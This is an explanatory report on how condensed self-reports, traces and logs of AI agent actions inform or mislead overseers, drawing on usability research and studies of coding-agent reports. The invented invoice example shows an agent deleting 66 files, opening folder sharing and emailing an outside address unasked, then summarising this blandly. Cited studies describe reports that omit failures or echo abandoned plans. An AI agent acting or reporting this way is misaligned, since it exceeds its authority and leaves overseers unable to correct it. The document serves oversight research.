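# Simplified records of AI agent actions for overseers with different expertise

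## Agents, action logs and the people who read them

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. A chatbot can explain how to file invoices, while an agent can open the folder, read the invoices, rename them and email them to somebody. One task can take dozens of actions, and most people responsible for the outcome read a shortened account of them. If the account omits an action, they may not know to stop or undo it.

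In this report, an action is a single operation, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. An overseer is anyone who reviews the agent's actions and can approve, stop or correct them. The overseer is often the principal, but a company may give the job to someone else.

### Between the request and the result

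A present-day agent combines a language model, which produces text, with software that turns that text into actions. The software gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools, and the model outputs a short structured message that names one tool and fills in its settings. The software runs the tool and returns the output to the model, which then picks the next tool. This repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user.

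Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, describe tools as both the sensors and the effectors of an agent. For example, one tool fetches weather data from the web, and another plots the data and saves the plot to the user's storage. The second kind of access creates risks. They note that an agent that can run code can also corrupt files or overwrite family photos, and that an agent that shops can leak a credit card number.

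### The log, the trace and the self-report

The surrounding software runs every tool, so it can record every call in an action log without the model's help. An entry typically gives the tool's name, the arguments (the settings the model filled in), the target (the file, account or address the tool acted on), the result and the time.

The arguments are easy to skip but often matter most. A "delete" action can remove a single file or, with the recursive setting, a folder and everything inside it. A reader who sees only the tool's name cannot tell whether the agent deleted a discarded draft or an entire archive.

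Real logs vary in how much of this they show. The user log in Mantis, a tool hosted at MIT's computer science laboratory, is a table with columns for the time, the user's message, the agent's command and the agent. In some rows, the software replaces the raw request with a plain-English description, which helps the reader but begins to depart from the original record.

Action logs don't explain why an agent did what it did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight, argues that simple-sounding questions, such as why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan, can be unanswerable in practice.

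In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) use "trace" to mean everything a system displays about an agent's progress: the planned steps, descriptions of the actions and the reasons for them, summaries, references and screenshots. They studied Magentic-UI, a research interface for agents that use a web browser. It lists each action under its step in the plan, and when the user collapses a step, a summary replaces the actions. A live view of the browser appears beside the text, and the user can open stored screenshots from the matching actions. The run ends with a "Final Answer".

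A trace can include things a log lacks, such as screenshots and commentary, and leave out things a log records. It mixes what the software recorded with what the model wrote, and the reader may not notice which is which. In a test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant who was using an agent to order a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. According to the on-screen text, the cart held three items. The participant believed this, although the browser, visible in the same interface, showed two.

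The self-report is the agent's own message telling the user what it did, and it is the only account many users read. The model writes it, so it can be wrong in ways that a log written by the surrounding software cannot. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents that misrepresent the output of their tools and on agents whose reports conceal failures. Even an honest self-report has to leave out details, because users don't want a long account of a small task.

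A simplified view is any account that contains less information than the action log, including the self-report, most traces and the plain-English log table.

### Three kinds of overseer

The lay principal uses an agent for everyday tasks and has no training in how it works. She reads the self-report, looks at the finished work and answers an occasional request for approval. She still chooses which accounts to connect, and she can refuse a request or halt the run. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that permissions determine when ChatGPT can read from a connected account and when it can act on the user's behalf. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such a user pursues her own goal while also judging whether each step towards it is safe.

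Bansal and colleagues sort what a user needs to know by time. Before and during a run, she should learn what the agent can do, what it is doing and what it is about to do. Afterwards, she should learn whether it reached the goal and whether it changed anything else. She can often check whether it reached the goal by looking at the work. Side effects are harder to check because they tend to be in places she has no reason to look, and some, such as a deleted folder, leave nothing to see.

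The skilled user or operator works with agents regularly and can follow a trace. In Magentic-UI, this person can edit the plan before the run, take over the browser during it, and approve or refuse irreversible steps. In a company, the operator may be an administrator who decides for everyone. Skilled users still have just as much to read. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

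Engineers and auditors read the log itself, usually after the event. In its documentation, OpenAI tells developers how to find out which subagent (a helper to which the main agent delegates work) ran a given command, and how to export a session's recorded traces. OpenAI also warns that the system does not indicate when it has cut a command's output short, so even the engineer's record can have unmarked gaps. An engineer can restore a backup, withdraw a tool or tighten the permissions for the next run, and an auditor can establish who was responsible, but neither can usually recall an email that has already been sent.

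This division of labour is awkward because the person who could still stop the email has the least detailed account of the run. The fullest account goes to someone who reads it only after the email has been sent.

The three labels describe a reader's relation to a task, and one person can move between them. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced software developer who relies too heavily on an agent when it writes code in a language new to them. Researchers have mostly studied people with some preparation. All twelve participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked for a large technology firm and already knew how agents operate. Conclusions about the shop owner or the pensioner are therefore largely inferred from studies of better-prepared readers.

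### Agents in ordinary inboxes

That gap mattered less when agents were typically overseen by programmers. In the autumn of 2026, two large companies began offering agents to the general public.

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a dot as an always-on agent with its own cloud computer. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do alone. Dots reached the cheaper Plus subscription on 2 December. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that they can now also sign in to websites with passwords the user has saved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an everyday example in which a dot notices a $300 price cut on a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request.

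Meta released Muse to adults in the United States on 8 September, three weeks before Dots came out. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent runs on a dedicated computer with its own browser and works across the apps a person uses daily. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Muse can send an email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user.

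The owner of a dot first sees its results, which the dot brings back for review, according to the release notes. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that the owner can give feedback, change direction or pause the dot at any time. Since late October, some American subscribers have also been able to text with their dot, which sends unprompted updates that may be relevant. A text message has little room for a record of a day's work, and there has to be some way of deciding which updates are relevant.

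Owners also see requests for approval. Muse must ask separately for each purchase, even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Meta and OpenAI both add an automatic check to the human one. Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) reports that a second Meta agent, Sentinel, helps keep Muse from doing things online that the user has not approved. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules that the owner can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

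A few products let the user see more detail on request. OpenAI announced in October that when several agents work in parallel under GPT-6 Pro, a model in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the user can follow their progress and open a completed task to see what each agent did. Designers use the term "progressive disclosure" for showing the essentials first and the detail on request.

Results and approval requests are useful to read, but neither lists the agent's operations. A tidy spreadsheet doesn't show that the agent emptied a folder while making it. An approval request at checkout lets an overseer stop an unwanted purchase, but not a deletion, unless deletions also trigger a request.

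### Twelve operations on a shop's invoices

In an invented example, the owner of a small shop asks her agent, "Please tidy up my invoices." The agent has access to her files and mailbox. It works for three minutes, and the software that runs it writes this log.

| No. | Time | Tool | Arguments | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:04 | list_files | recursive | /Invoices | 214 files |
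| 2 | 10:02:09 | read_text | all files | /Invoices | 187 read, 27 scans unreadable |
| 3 | 10:02:51 | create_folder | 2024, 2025, 2026 | /Invoices | 3 created |
| 4 | 10:02:58 | move_files | by year, skip /old | /Invoices | 148 moved |
| 5 | 10:03:20 | rename_files | date, supplier, amount | year folders | 148 renamed |
| 6 | 10:03:41 | find_duplicates | same supplier and amount | /Invoices/old | 39 possible matches |
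| 7 | 10:03:55 | delete | recursive, bypass trash | /Invoices/old | 66 files deleted |
| 8 | 10:04:10 | create_sheet | date, supplier, amount | /Invoices/list | 148 rows |
| 9 | 10:04:32 | search_mail | "accountant" | shop mailbox | 2 messages, latest March 2023 |
| 10 | 10:04:40 | set_sharing | anyone with the link | /Invoices | changed from owner only |
| 11 | 10:04:49 | send_email | link to /Invoices | accounts@ledgerhouse.example | sent |
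| 12 | 10:05:02 | list_files | recursive | /Invoices | 149 files |

**The one-sentence view**

> I sorted your invoices by year, renamed them and listed them in a spreadsheet.

**The five-line view**

> - Sorted 148 invoices into folders for 2024, 2025 and 2026.
> - Renamed each file by date, supplier and amount.
> - Cleared out old duplicates.
> - Made a spreadsheet that lists the invoices.
> - Shared the folder with your accountant.

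**The full view**

> 1. Looked through the Invoices folder and found 214 files.
> 2. Read 187 of them; could not read 27 scans.
> 3. Created folders for 2024, 2025 and 2026.
> 4. Moved 148 invoices into those folders.
> 5. Renamed the 148 invoices.
> 6. Looked for duplicates in the folder "old" and found 39 possible ones.
> 7. Permanently deleted the folder "old" with its 66 files.
> 8. Made a spreadsheet of the 148 invoices.
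> 9. Searched your mailbox for your accountant's address.
> 10. Changed the Invoices folder from private to open to anyone with the link.
> 11. Emailed the link to accounts@ledgerhouse.example.
> 12. Checked the folder again and found 149 files.

Three of the twelve operations are risky actions, meaning they could cause serious or irreversible harm or exceed what the principal authorised. The agent permanently deleted 66 files (operation 7), made the shop's invoices accessible to anyone with the link (operation 10) and sent that link to an outside address (operation 11). The owner had not explicitly asked for any of these actions.

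The one-sentence view refers to four operations, none of them risky. It is true, but it gives her no reason to ask anything. The five-line view refers to eight operations, including all three risky ones. But it uses "old duplicates" for 66 files, of which the agent had found only 39 possible duplicates. It had matched those by supplier and amount alone, so two months' rent would also match. The other 27 were the scans it could not read. "Shared the folder with your accountant" sounds like a courtesy and leaves out the open link.

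The owner could work most of this out from the full view if she read all twelve lines and compared the second, sixth and seventh. She still wouldn't learn that the agent took the address from correspondence that ended in March 2023. The shop may have changed accountants since then. The date appears only in the log, in the result of a routine mailbox search, and anyone shortening the record would cut that sort of entry first.

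When overseers read less than an agent's full log, in this shop or elsewhere, which details are lost from one view to the next, and can those details be dangerous?

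## Progressive disclosure and other ways to simplify a record

With progressive disclosure, a simplified view leaves out details but keeps them easy for the reader to reach. For example, the shop owner might read "Cleared out old duplicates" and open the full entry with one click. Keeping the full entry in a file she has never heard of would not count as progressive disclosure.

*Progressive Disclosure* (2026), by the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, defines the technique as showing only the most important options at first and revealing the specialised ones, on a secondary display, when the user asks for them. A phone's camera app, for example, opens with the shutter, zoom and flash, and keeps the manual settings in a "Pro" mode. For an agent's record, this means a short first view with a visible control that lets the same reader open the rest. Nielsen insists that the control be visible,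 because users can't tell an invisible second level from a missing feature.

### From word processors to agents

Nielsen traces the evidence back to 1984, when John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM published their "training wheels" study. They gave beginners a commercial word processor with its advanced functions blocked, so that choosing one only displayed a message that it was not available. These beginners took less time to learn to type a letter than beginners using the full program, and did better on a comprehension test afterwards. The full-program group spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the blocked version made impossible. Their companion paper, *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, reported more efficient learning in two experiments, one on learning by doing and one on learning by the book.

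The study is a slightly odd foundation for progressive disclosure because the learners could not open the hidden part at all. Its result is evidence that removing functions helps beginners, but it doesn't tell us whether people look for hidden things when they need them. The study also hid commands, which do nothing unless someone uses them. A simplified record can hide actions the agent has already taken, such as a deletion, which have effects even if nobody reads about them.

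The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman worked on displaying information rather than commands. His 1996 rule for large data sets was "overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand". The viewer starts with a coarse view of the whole collection, narrows it down and then opens single items. This is closer to what an overseer needs, because an overview of twelve operations has to represent all twelve in some form, while a summary can leave some out.

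Designers also need a rule for what goes on the first level. For menus, Nielsen recommends choosing the items people use most often, and he thinks people should be able to finish about 80% of their tasks without opening another level. That rule would be dangerous for an action log because it could hide rare but important actions. The invoice agent moved and renamed 148 files and deleted one folder, and its owner needs to know about the deletion.

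Nielsen also says never to hide information that is critical to a decision, and this rule should take precedence here. He considers it deceptive for a checkout to first show a $24.99 delivery charge at the fifth step. For agents, he would put the outcome on the first level, along with any critical action awaiting approval, such as spending money, emailing a person or deleting files. The step-by-step trace would be one click away. He compares an agent that reports all 60 of its tool calls to a settings page with 60 switches, and considers both unusable.

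This works for an agent that asks before acting, but the invoice agent deleted the folder without asking, so no approval was pending. Nielsen also wants bad news not to be hidden, which requires someone to recognise the deletion as bad news. He expects that in runs lasting days, the agent will decide what to raise and what to defer, because no designer can plan each message in advance. The owner would then depend on the judgement of the agent that mistook 66 files for duplicates.

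### One deletion, five treatments

Four other operations also shorten a record, and it is easy to confuse them with progressive disclosure:

- Grouping merges several entries into one, often a count.
- Filtering leaves an entry out.
- Rewording turns a technical entry into a plain sentence.
- Access restriction keeps the entry but prevents a particular reader from opening it.

A product can apply any of these methods to operation 7 in the invoice log. In that operation, the agent deleted the folder "old" and its 66 files, bypassing the trash.

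| Treatment | What the owner sees | What she can still recover |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive disclosure | "Tidied the folder 'old'", with a button for details | The whole entry, if she presses the button |
| Grouping | "Made 362 file changes" | The total, but not that 66 of the changes were deletions |
| Filtering | Nothing | Nothing, including the fact that an entry is missing |
| Rewording | "Cleared out old duplicates" | That some files are gone, but not how many or whether the trash still holds them |
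| Access restriction | "Details available to your administrator" | That an entry exists and whom to ask |

The 362 changes are 148 moves, 148 renames and 66 deletions. Grouping the renames together would have done the owner very little harm, because they are all the same kind of action and she can undo them. The harm comes from including the deletions in the same count. Rewording can also be nearly harmless. For example, "Permanently deleted the folder 'old' with its 66 files" is plain English and keeps almost everything that matters in the original entry.

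Filtering is the hardest to notice. If the entries are numbered, readers can spot a missing one when the numbers jump from 6 to 8, but designers rarely have a reason to keep the original numbers in a simplified view. When access to an entry is restricted, readers at least know there is something to ask about, provided the screen mentions the entry. Restricting access can also be justified, for instance when a log contains customers' personal data.

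The design company IF includes progressive disclosure in its catalogue of design patterns and illustrates it with an automated service. One screen shows that a task was completed yesterday. The next shows which service did it and on what date, and offers digital proof. Part of the purpose is redress, since people who want to complain need to know who or what made the decision.

The *Changelog* for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains an example of filtering. People who follow a session through the Remote Control feature can see the tool calls of a subagent running in the foreground, but only the status of one running in the background, which is the default. The background subagent's actions may well still be recorded in a log.

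### Whether people open the next layer

Of the five treatments, progressive disclosure loses the least information in theory. In practice, that depends on readers opening the hidden details, and the most useful numbers on whether they do come from a type of document much duller than an agent's log.

A layered privacy notice is a one-screen summary with a link to the full policy. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (2009), McDonald, Reeder and colleagues gave each of 749 internet users one policy to read and asked multiple-choice questions about it. The policies came from six companies, all renamed "Acme". Each participant got the full text, a layered notice (which existed for three of the companies), or a report from Privacy Finder, a tool that describes a company's practices in standardised bullet points.

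The hardest question was whether the policy allowed Acme to use the reader's phone number for telemarketing. Guessing among the three possible answers would have been right 33% of the time. Among readers of the Privacy Finder report, 61% answered correctly, compared with 39% of those who read the full text and 28% of those who read the layered notice. Readers of the layered notice were supposed to continue to the full policy if they couldn't find the answer on the short page, but McDonald and colleagues concluded that few did.

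They inferred this from the wrong answers and did not report clicks. But in earlier testing they had found that people rarely expanded the Privacy Finder report, which normally hides some details behind links. They therefore put the whole report on one page for this study, so its good score is for a standardised text with all the details visible.

The averages also make layering look more uniformly harmful than it was. Only three companies had a layered version. When each was compared with the same company's full text, accuracy on telemarketing fell from 41% to 16% for Microsoft and from 42% to 33% for IBM, but rose from 26% to 34% for O'Reilly, whose layered notice the researchers had written.

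The contents of the short page probably matter more than having two layers. Another question was whether the company linked to a web form for leaving its marketing list. O'Reilly's short page explained how to opt out, and 92% of its readers answered correctly. Microsoft's short page also had the link, but its text, "Or use our Web form", didn't indicate the form's purpose, and only 18% of its readers answered correctly. An agent's summary with a button marked "More" would have the same problem.

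Readers did not seem to feel they were missing anything. They rated the layered notices easier to understand than the other two formats (4.8 versus 4.4 on a seven-point scale), and they answered faster on telemarketing than readers of the full text. This is a problem for oversight, because an overseer who feels well informed has little reason to open the next layer.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied how extra detail affects people's opinion of a system. They built a meter that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is while the user types. One version showed only a gauge, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. Before trying them, the 74 participants expected the version with coloured words to be somewhat more accurate. After using both, they split evenly, with 37 preferring each version.

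Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. The other, more worrying reason for the shift is that nearly a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge believed it took the whole text into account. Both versions used the same model, which scored single words, but the colours made its mistakes visible. One participant was bothered that the meter had marked "isolated" as unimportant when the word expressed their most negative thought.

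In a second study, Springer and Whittaker had twelve students write while thinking aloud. Six saw the coloured words as they typed. The other six saw them only after finishing, when they pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" The procedure required them to press it, so the study doesn't show how many people would have done so on their own. Four of the twelve thought the gauge and the colours contradicted each other. Some had assumed the gauge compared the numbers of positive and negative words, but a single strong word could outweigh several mild ones.

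Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, including feedback that hides potential errors, while they form a rough idea of how the system works. This is bad advice for an overseer, whose job is to catch the errors, though it may be fine for a mood meter, where a wrong reading does no harm. If a plain gauge can make people overestimate a simple word counter, a tidy one-line report can presumably make them overestimate an agent.

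Neither study involved agents, and the shop owner could be more or less likely than the volunteers to read past the first page. She cares more about her own invoices than a volunteer cares about Acme's privacy policy. But many volunteers seem to have stopped at the first page even though they had a specific question to answer, and an owner who reads "I sorted your invoices" has no question in mind.

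### Fitting the detail to the reader

Designers can also decide in advance what each kind of reader should get. IEEE, the engineers' association, did this in IEEE 7001, its 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard distinguishes five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own transparency scale, from 0 (none) to 5.

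For users, levels 1 and 2 require documentation and interactive training material. At level 3, users can ask for a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5 the system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to their needs. A separate scale for investigators is mostly about recorded data. A system can therefore do well for one group and badly for the other. For example, the invoice agent keeps a log that would be useful to an investigator but gives its owner only one sentence.

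In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of agent transparency that divides information by content instead of by audience. Level 1 covers the agent's current actions and goals. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds its predictions and their uncertainty. For operation 7, level 1 would be the deletion, level 2 would add the belief that the folder held only duplicates, and level 3 would add the prediction that the owner would lose nothing she needed.

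Researchers have tested the model mostly with people directing simulated military vehicles. In a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues, an agent recommended two plans for every mission and the participant chose between them. Performance and trust both rose as the display added reasoning and then predictions, without an increase in workload or response time. In a task about choosing convoy routes, Wright and colleagues found that people who could see the agent's reasoning were less likely to follow its bad suggestions, but adding ambiguous information made them more compliant again.

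These participants judged a single proposal before anything happened. Overseers of everyday agents often face dozens of finished actions, so the workload result may not carry over to them. Still, workload did not measurably increase in the vehicle experiment or with the mood meter, even though the usual argument for hiding detail is that it overwhelms people. Some detail seems to add little workload, at least when it bears directly on what the person is judging.

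### "Read 3 files"

In February 2026, the argument about overload came up over Claude Code, which many engineers used every day. Claude Code runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and prints what it is doing as it works. It used to name every file it read. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) shows the older display, which lists package.json, tsconfig.json and README.md separately, each with the number of lines the agent read. Version 2.1.20 replaced these entries with one line, "Read 3 files", and users had to press a keyboard shortcut to see the details. Anthropic's release notes for 27 January (Anthropic, 2026) mentioned the collapsed groups only to say that "Reading" would now change to "Read" on completion.

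Boris Cherny gave the company's reasons on the forum Hacker News. When Claude Code first came out, its model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went off course. A year later it often ran for minutes, hours or even days, and the output could overwhelm a terminal, which has little space and a single font size. Cherny described the aim as progressive disclosure. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for more than a month before the release. He wrote that most users preferred it, although the team had "missed the mark" for some.

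The staff trial may be part of the explanation. According to Simon Willison's notes on an interview with the Claude Code team, the team gives new features to Anthropic's employees first and releases only the ones they keep using. These employees probably know the agent unusually well and are more comfortable than most people letting it run.

Most of the objectors in the thread wanted the file names back, not the full output. One chief technology officer explained that the word "payment" may appear in several unrelated areas of a large codebase, so the agent can easily start in the wrong one. A user who sees the names in the first three seconds, he or she said, can decide whether to stop the agent or move on to other work. Another developer asked what useful information "Read 4 files" contained. Cherny replied that the team was looking for a balance and did not want to hide everything, but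 he gave no example of what a user could do with the number.

A third developer had watched Claude Code read an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers. The developer reported the problem to Anthropic on 8 January, before the release notes mentioned collapsed groups, and wrote that its extent would have gone unnoticed if the file access hadn't been visible. Someone else replied that anyone who relies on spotting one message among so much output was never secure, since an agent could also write a "test" that quietly sends the key to an attacker. That is correct about prevention, but the file name did reveal this problem, and a count would not have.

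The most telling complaint about the glanceable summary came from a screen-reader user who is also chief technology officer of an accessibility company. Software reads the terminal aloud to them line by line, so they can't skim. The new default gave them only a count, while the alternative at the time added the agent's reasoning, its subagents' transcripts and whole files to the audio. The inline file names shown before the change had been a usable middle ground.

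Another commenter under Boris's post wanted less detail, and asked for an option to hide all the code and show only summaries, plans, decisions and questions. So even among programmers, no single default would have satisfied everyone.

Anthropic responded by changing verbose mode. It used to print nearly everything, but now it shows file paths and search patterns, and the shortcut Ctrl+O opens the agent's reasoning and its subagents' output. This met the original request for users who found the setting, but it confused people who had relied on the old mode, including a developer whose scripts used its output for logging. Cherny conceded that the team should probably have renamed the mode. Another user complained that Ctrl+O showed details for only the last four messages and that the rest needed a second shortcut, so part of the record was now three levels down.

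The default changed only slightly. On 17 February Anthropic began to show the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent is working on it. According to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, a page for an unofficial patch that was online in June, the name disappears when the line collapses, and "Read 3 files" remains. The patch restores the names. In July the Anthropic settings page still described verbose output as an option that users switch on. In January a user of Cursor, a rival coding tool, had reported much the same problem with missing filenames in the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*.

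Qwen Code, another coding agent, has the opposite default. According to Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, it shows all details until the user chooses the compact view, and it remembers that choice. Even the compact view keeps confirmations, errors and shell commands expanded. Since an agent can delete files with a shell command, this is a sensible way to decide what stays visible, and better than deciding by frequency.

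Anthropic's change affected only the display. Sawers reports that Claude Code still stored full session logs on the user's computer, and that one developer built a free tool that reconstructs the file reads, edits and searches from them. A programmer who disliked the new view could therefore change a setting, install a patch or read the logs, but the owner of a small shop would more likely be stuck with the default. The temporary file name wouldn't help her much either, because she would see it only if she were watching at that moment, and people hand work to an agent so that they don't have to watch.

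## Which operations drop out of a report

The dispute over "Read 3 files" was about a display that Anthropic's staff had designed. But an agent writes a new closing message after each task, and nobody decides in advance what it will mention. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared thousands of these messages with the agents' action logs and found that, on average, a message referred to about one action in eleven.

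The data came from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions from developers who worked on their own projects and agreed to share the records. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, each of which is one action.

### Four measures on a ten-step session

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every action into one of six types: reading, writing, executing a command, fetching something over the network, organising the work (to-do lists and subagents), and other. They then compared the agent's stated plan, the log, and the self-report from each session. A language model split the plan into steps and the report into separate claims.

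A small invented session shows how the measures work. A developer asks an agent to correct the rounding on an invoice page. The agent answers, "I'll read the invoice code, fix the rounding and run the tests." The log then reads:

| No. | Action | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invoice code | read |
| 2 | Read the price code | read |
| 3 | Ran the tests; two failed | execute |
| 4 | Read the failing tests | read |
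| 5 | Fetched a web page about rounding | network |
| 6 | Read the settings file | read |
| 7 | Deleted a folder of old test data | execute |
| 8 | Read the invoice code again | read |
| 9 | Changed the rounding in the invoice code | write |
| 10 | Added a line to the change notes | write |

The agent closes with, "I read the invoice code, fixed the rounding and ran the tests." Each of the three claims is literally true.

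**Omission** is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to. Each claim can match at most one action. Here the claims match actions 1, 9 and 3.

> Omission = 1 − (matched actions ÷ all logged actions) = 1 − 3/10 = 0.70

**Recoverability** is how well a reader can rebuild the log from the report alone. The reader in the study was a language model, which listed the types of action the report implied. The list's F1 score combines precision (the share of the list that is correct) with recall (the share of the log that the list covers). A reader of the rounding report would list one read, one write and one execute, which are all correct but cover only three of the ten actions.

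> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.3 ÷ 1.3 = 0.46

**Divergence** is how far the agent departed from its plan. It is calculated from the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the plan and the log, which is the longest series of steps that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The plan was read, write, execute. The agent executed nothing after its first write, so only two of those steps occur in the log in the planned order.

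> Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan = 1 − 2/3 = 0.33

**Repair** is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log, and negative in the opposite case.

> Repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report = (3 − 2)/3 = 0.33

The rounding report describes the work in the order it was planned, not the order it happened. The tests ran before the fix and failed, and nobody has tested the fix, but a developer who reads the report will assume that the tests ran after the fix and passed.

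### Four claims for 59 actions

Across 5,115 sessions, the mean omission rate was 0.906 and the median was 0.949. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. This difference explains most of the omission, because four claims can match at most four actions, leaving 55 of 59 unmatched, a rate of 0.93. The measure also slightly overstates omission when a claim summarizes several actions. For example, "updated all seven pages" counts as a reference to one edit, although the reader learns about seven.

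The reconstruction score, an F1 score, has the same problem. Its mean was 0.202 and its median 0.143, but a list of four correct items can't score above 0.127 against a log of 59 actions, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had told the model not to pad its list with plausible guesses. They say the mean shows that about a fifth of the agent's actions were recovered, which is imprecise because F1 is not the share of actions recovered. For example, the reader of the rounding report recovered 30% of the log and scored 0.46.

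A more serious difficulty is that they took only the last message of each session as the self-report, while the log covered the whole session. The sessions average about seven agent messages, and some of the earlier ones presumably told the developer about earlier work. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the earlier messages matter. In that study, a coding agent worked through 37 programming problems in four stages, from investigation to an assessment of the remaining risk. A model then answered 4,799 questions about what had happened. It scored 24% when it saw only the latest report, 52% with all the reports up to that point, and 93% with the full record. The omission rate would therefore probably be lower than 0.906 if every message were counted, though the gap between 52% and 93% suggests that a great deal would still be missing.

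The results on plans are harder to interpret. Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, and mean divergence was 0.357. Median repair was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). In the sessions that departed furthest from the plan, the report tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the actual work.

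Some of that correlation follows from the definitions of divergence and repair. When divergence is zero, the whole plan occurs in the log in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and repair can't be positive. The more of the plan an agent drops, the more room there is for a positive score. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and the relationship barely changed, but that control doesn't remove this dependence. The drift may well be real, and the rounding report shows what it would look like, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

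A report that omits many operations is only a very weak sign of trouble for overseers. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

### The check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested both steps that required a model to interpret text. Plan extraction passed, with an F1 of 0.814 against the 0.75 threshold they had set beforehand.

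The matching of claims to actions was not reliable. Simple rules matched claims that named a file or a command, and a model adjudicator decided most of the others, about half of all claims. On a sample of 99 claims, the adjudicator found support in the log for 67%, while a human coder found it for 36%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .185. The paper therefore draws no conclusions from the adjudicator's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support.

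They kept the omission rate, arguing that a lenient adjudicator can only credit a report with too many actions, so the true rate would be even higher. This is reasonable for the total but less helpful for learning which actions the reports mention, because the coder judged whether any action supported the claim, not whether the adjudicator had picked the right one.

The study has other limits. All the sessions were about coding, 82.9% of them used Claude Code, and the model that read the reports belonged to the same family as most of the agents. No person read the reports, so the study can't show what a developer would have understood from them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to repeat the analysis outside coding, but one of the two datasets they considered recorded the agent's clicks but not what it wrote, and they did not process the other in time.

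### Seven kinds of omission

An overseer doesn't much care whether a report covers 9% or 15% of the log. She cares whether the missing part includes a deletion.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 commands that matched a pattern for irreversible operations, or 0.3% of all actions. These were forced pushes (which overwrite the shared copy of a project), hard resets (which discard unsaved work) and recursive deletions. Their paper doesn't give the number that appeared in the self-reports, and no other published study seems to report omissions by type of action. At the average reporting rate, the self-reports would have mentioned about 108 of the 1,148. But agents don't choose at random what to mention, and they may well report a deletion more often than a file read.

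There is some evidence about particular kinds of omission, of very uneven quality. The examples in this table come from the shop owner's invoices.

| Kind | Example | Evidence on how often reports leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and searches | Searching the mailbox for "accountant" | None |
| Failed attempts | 27 scans the agent could not read | Indirect measurement, coding agents |
| Default choices and assumptions | Treating the same supplier and amount as a duplicate | Simulated test, older models |
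| Changes of permission | Opening the folder to anyone with the link | Test of withdrawn approvals only |
| Network transfers | Emailing the link | Individual cases |
| Deletions | Erasing the folder "old" | None |
| Checks never run | Opening the files before erasing them | Measured share of reports with false or unsupported claims, coding agents |

**Reads and searches** probably make up much of what reports omit, though this is an inference from how little room a message with four claims has for them. The omission is usually harmless, but a read can matter when the agent had no reason to access the data. In a joint test, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three unnamed models 12 routine jobs, such as handling refunds and preparing for new employees, with no attacker involved. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues,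 June 2026) reports that agents often finished the job but still mishandled data, for example by opening information they didn't need.

Reports conveyed **failed attempts** poorly in the study by Xu and colleagues. For every question, they compared what a reader of the reports could answer with what the agent could answer. An automatic classifier attributed 89% of the shortfall on failures to information that the reports had not conveyed, compared with 71% across all kinds of information. These percentages are shares of what readers missed, not of all failures that occurred.

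In one case, an agent wanted to test the original version of some code, so it backed up its fix and reverted the files. The script crashed before any test ran. The agent restored the fix from the backup and tried again, but it reported only the results of the later attempt. No work was lost, but for a while the fix had existed only in a temporary backup, and the developer might have wanted to know that the agent works that way.

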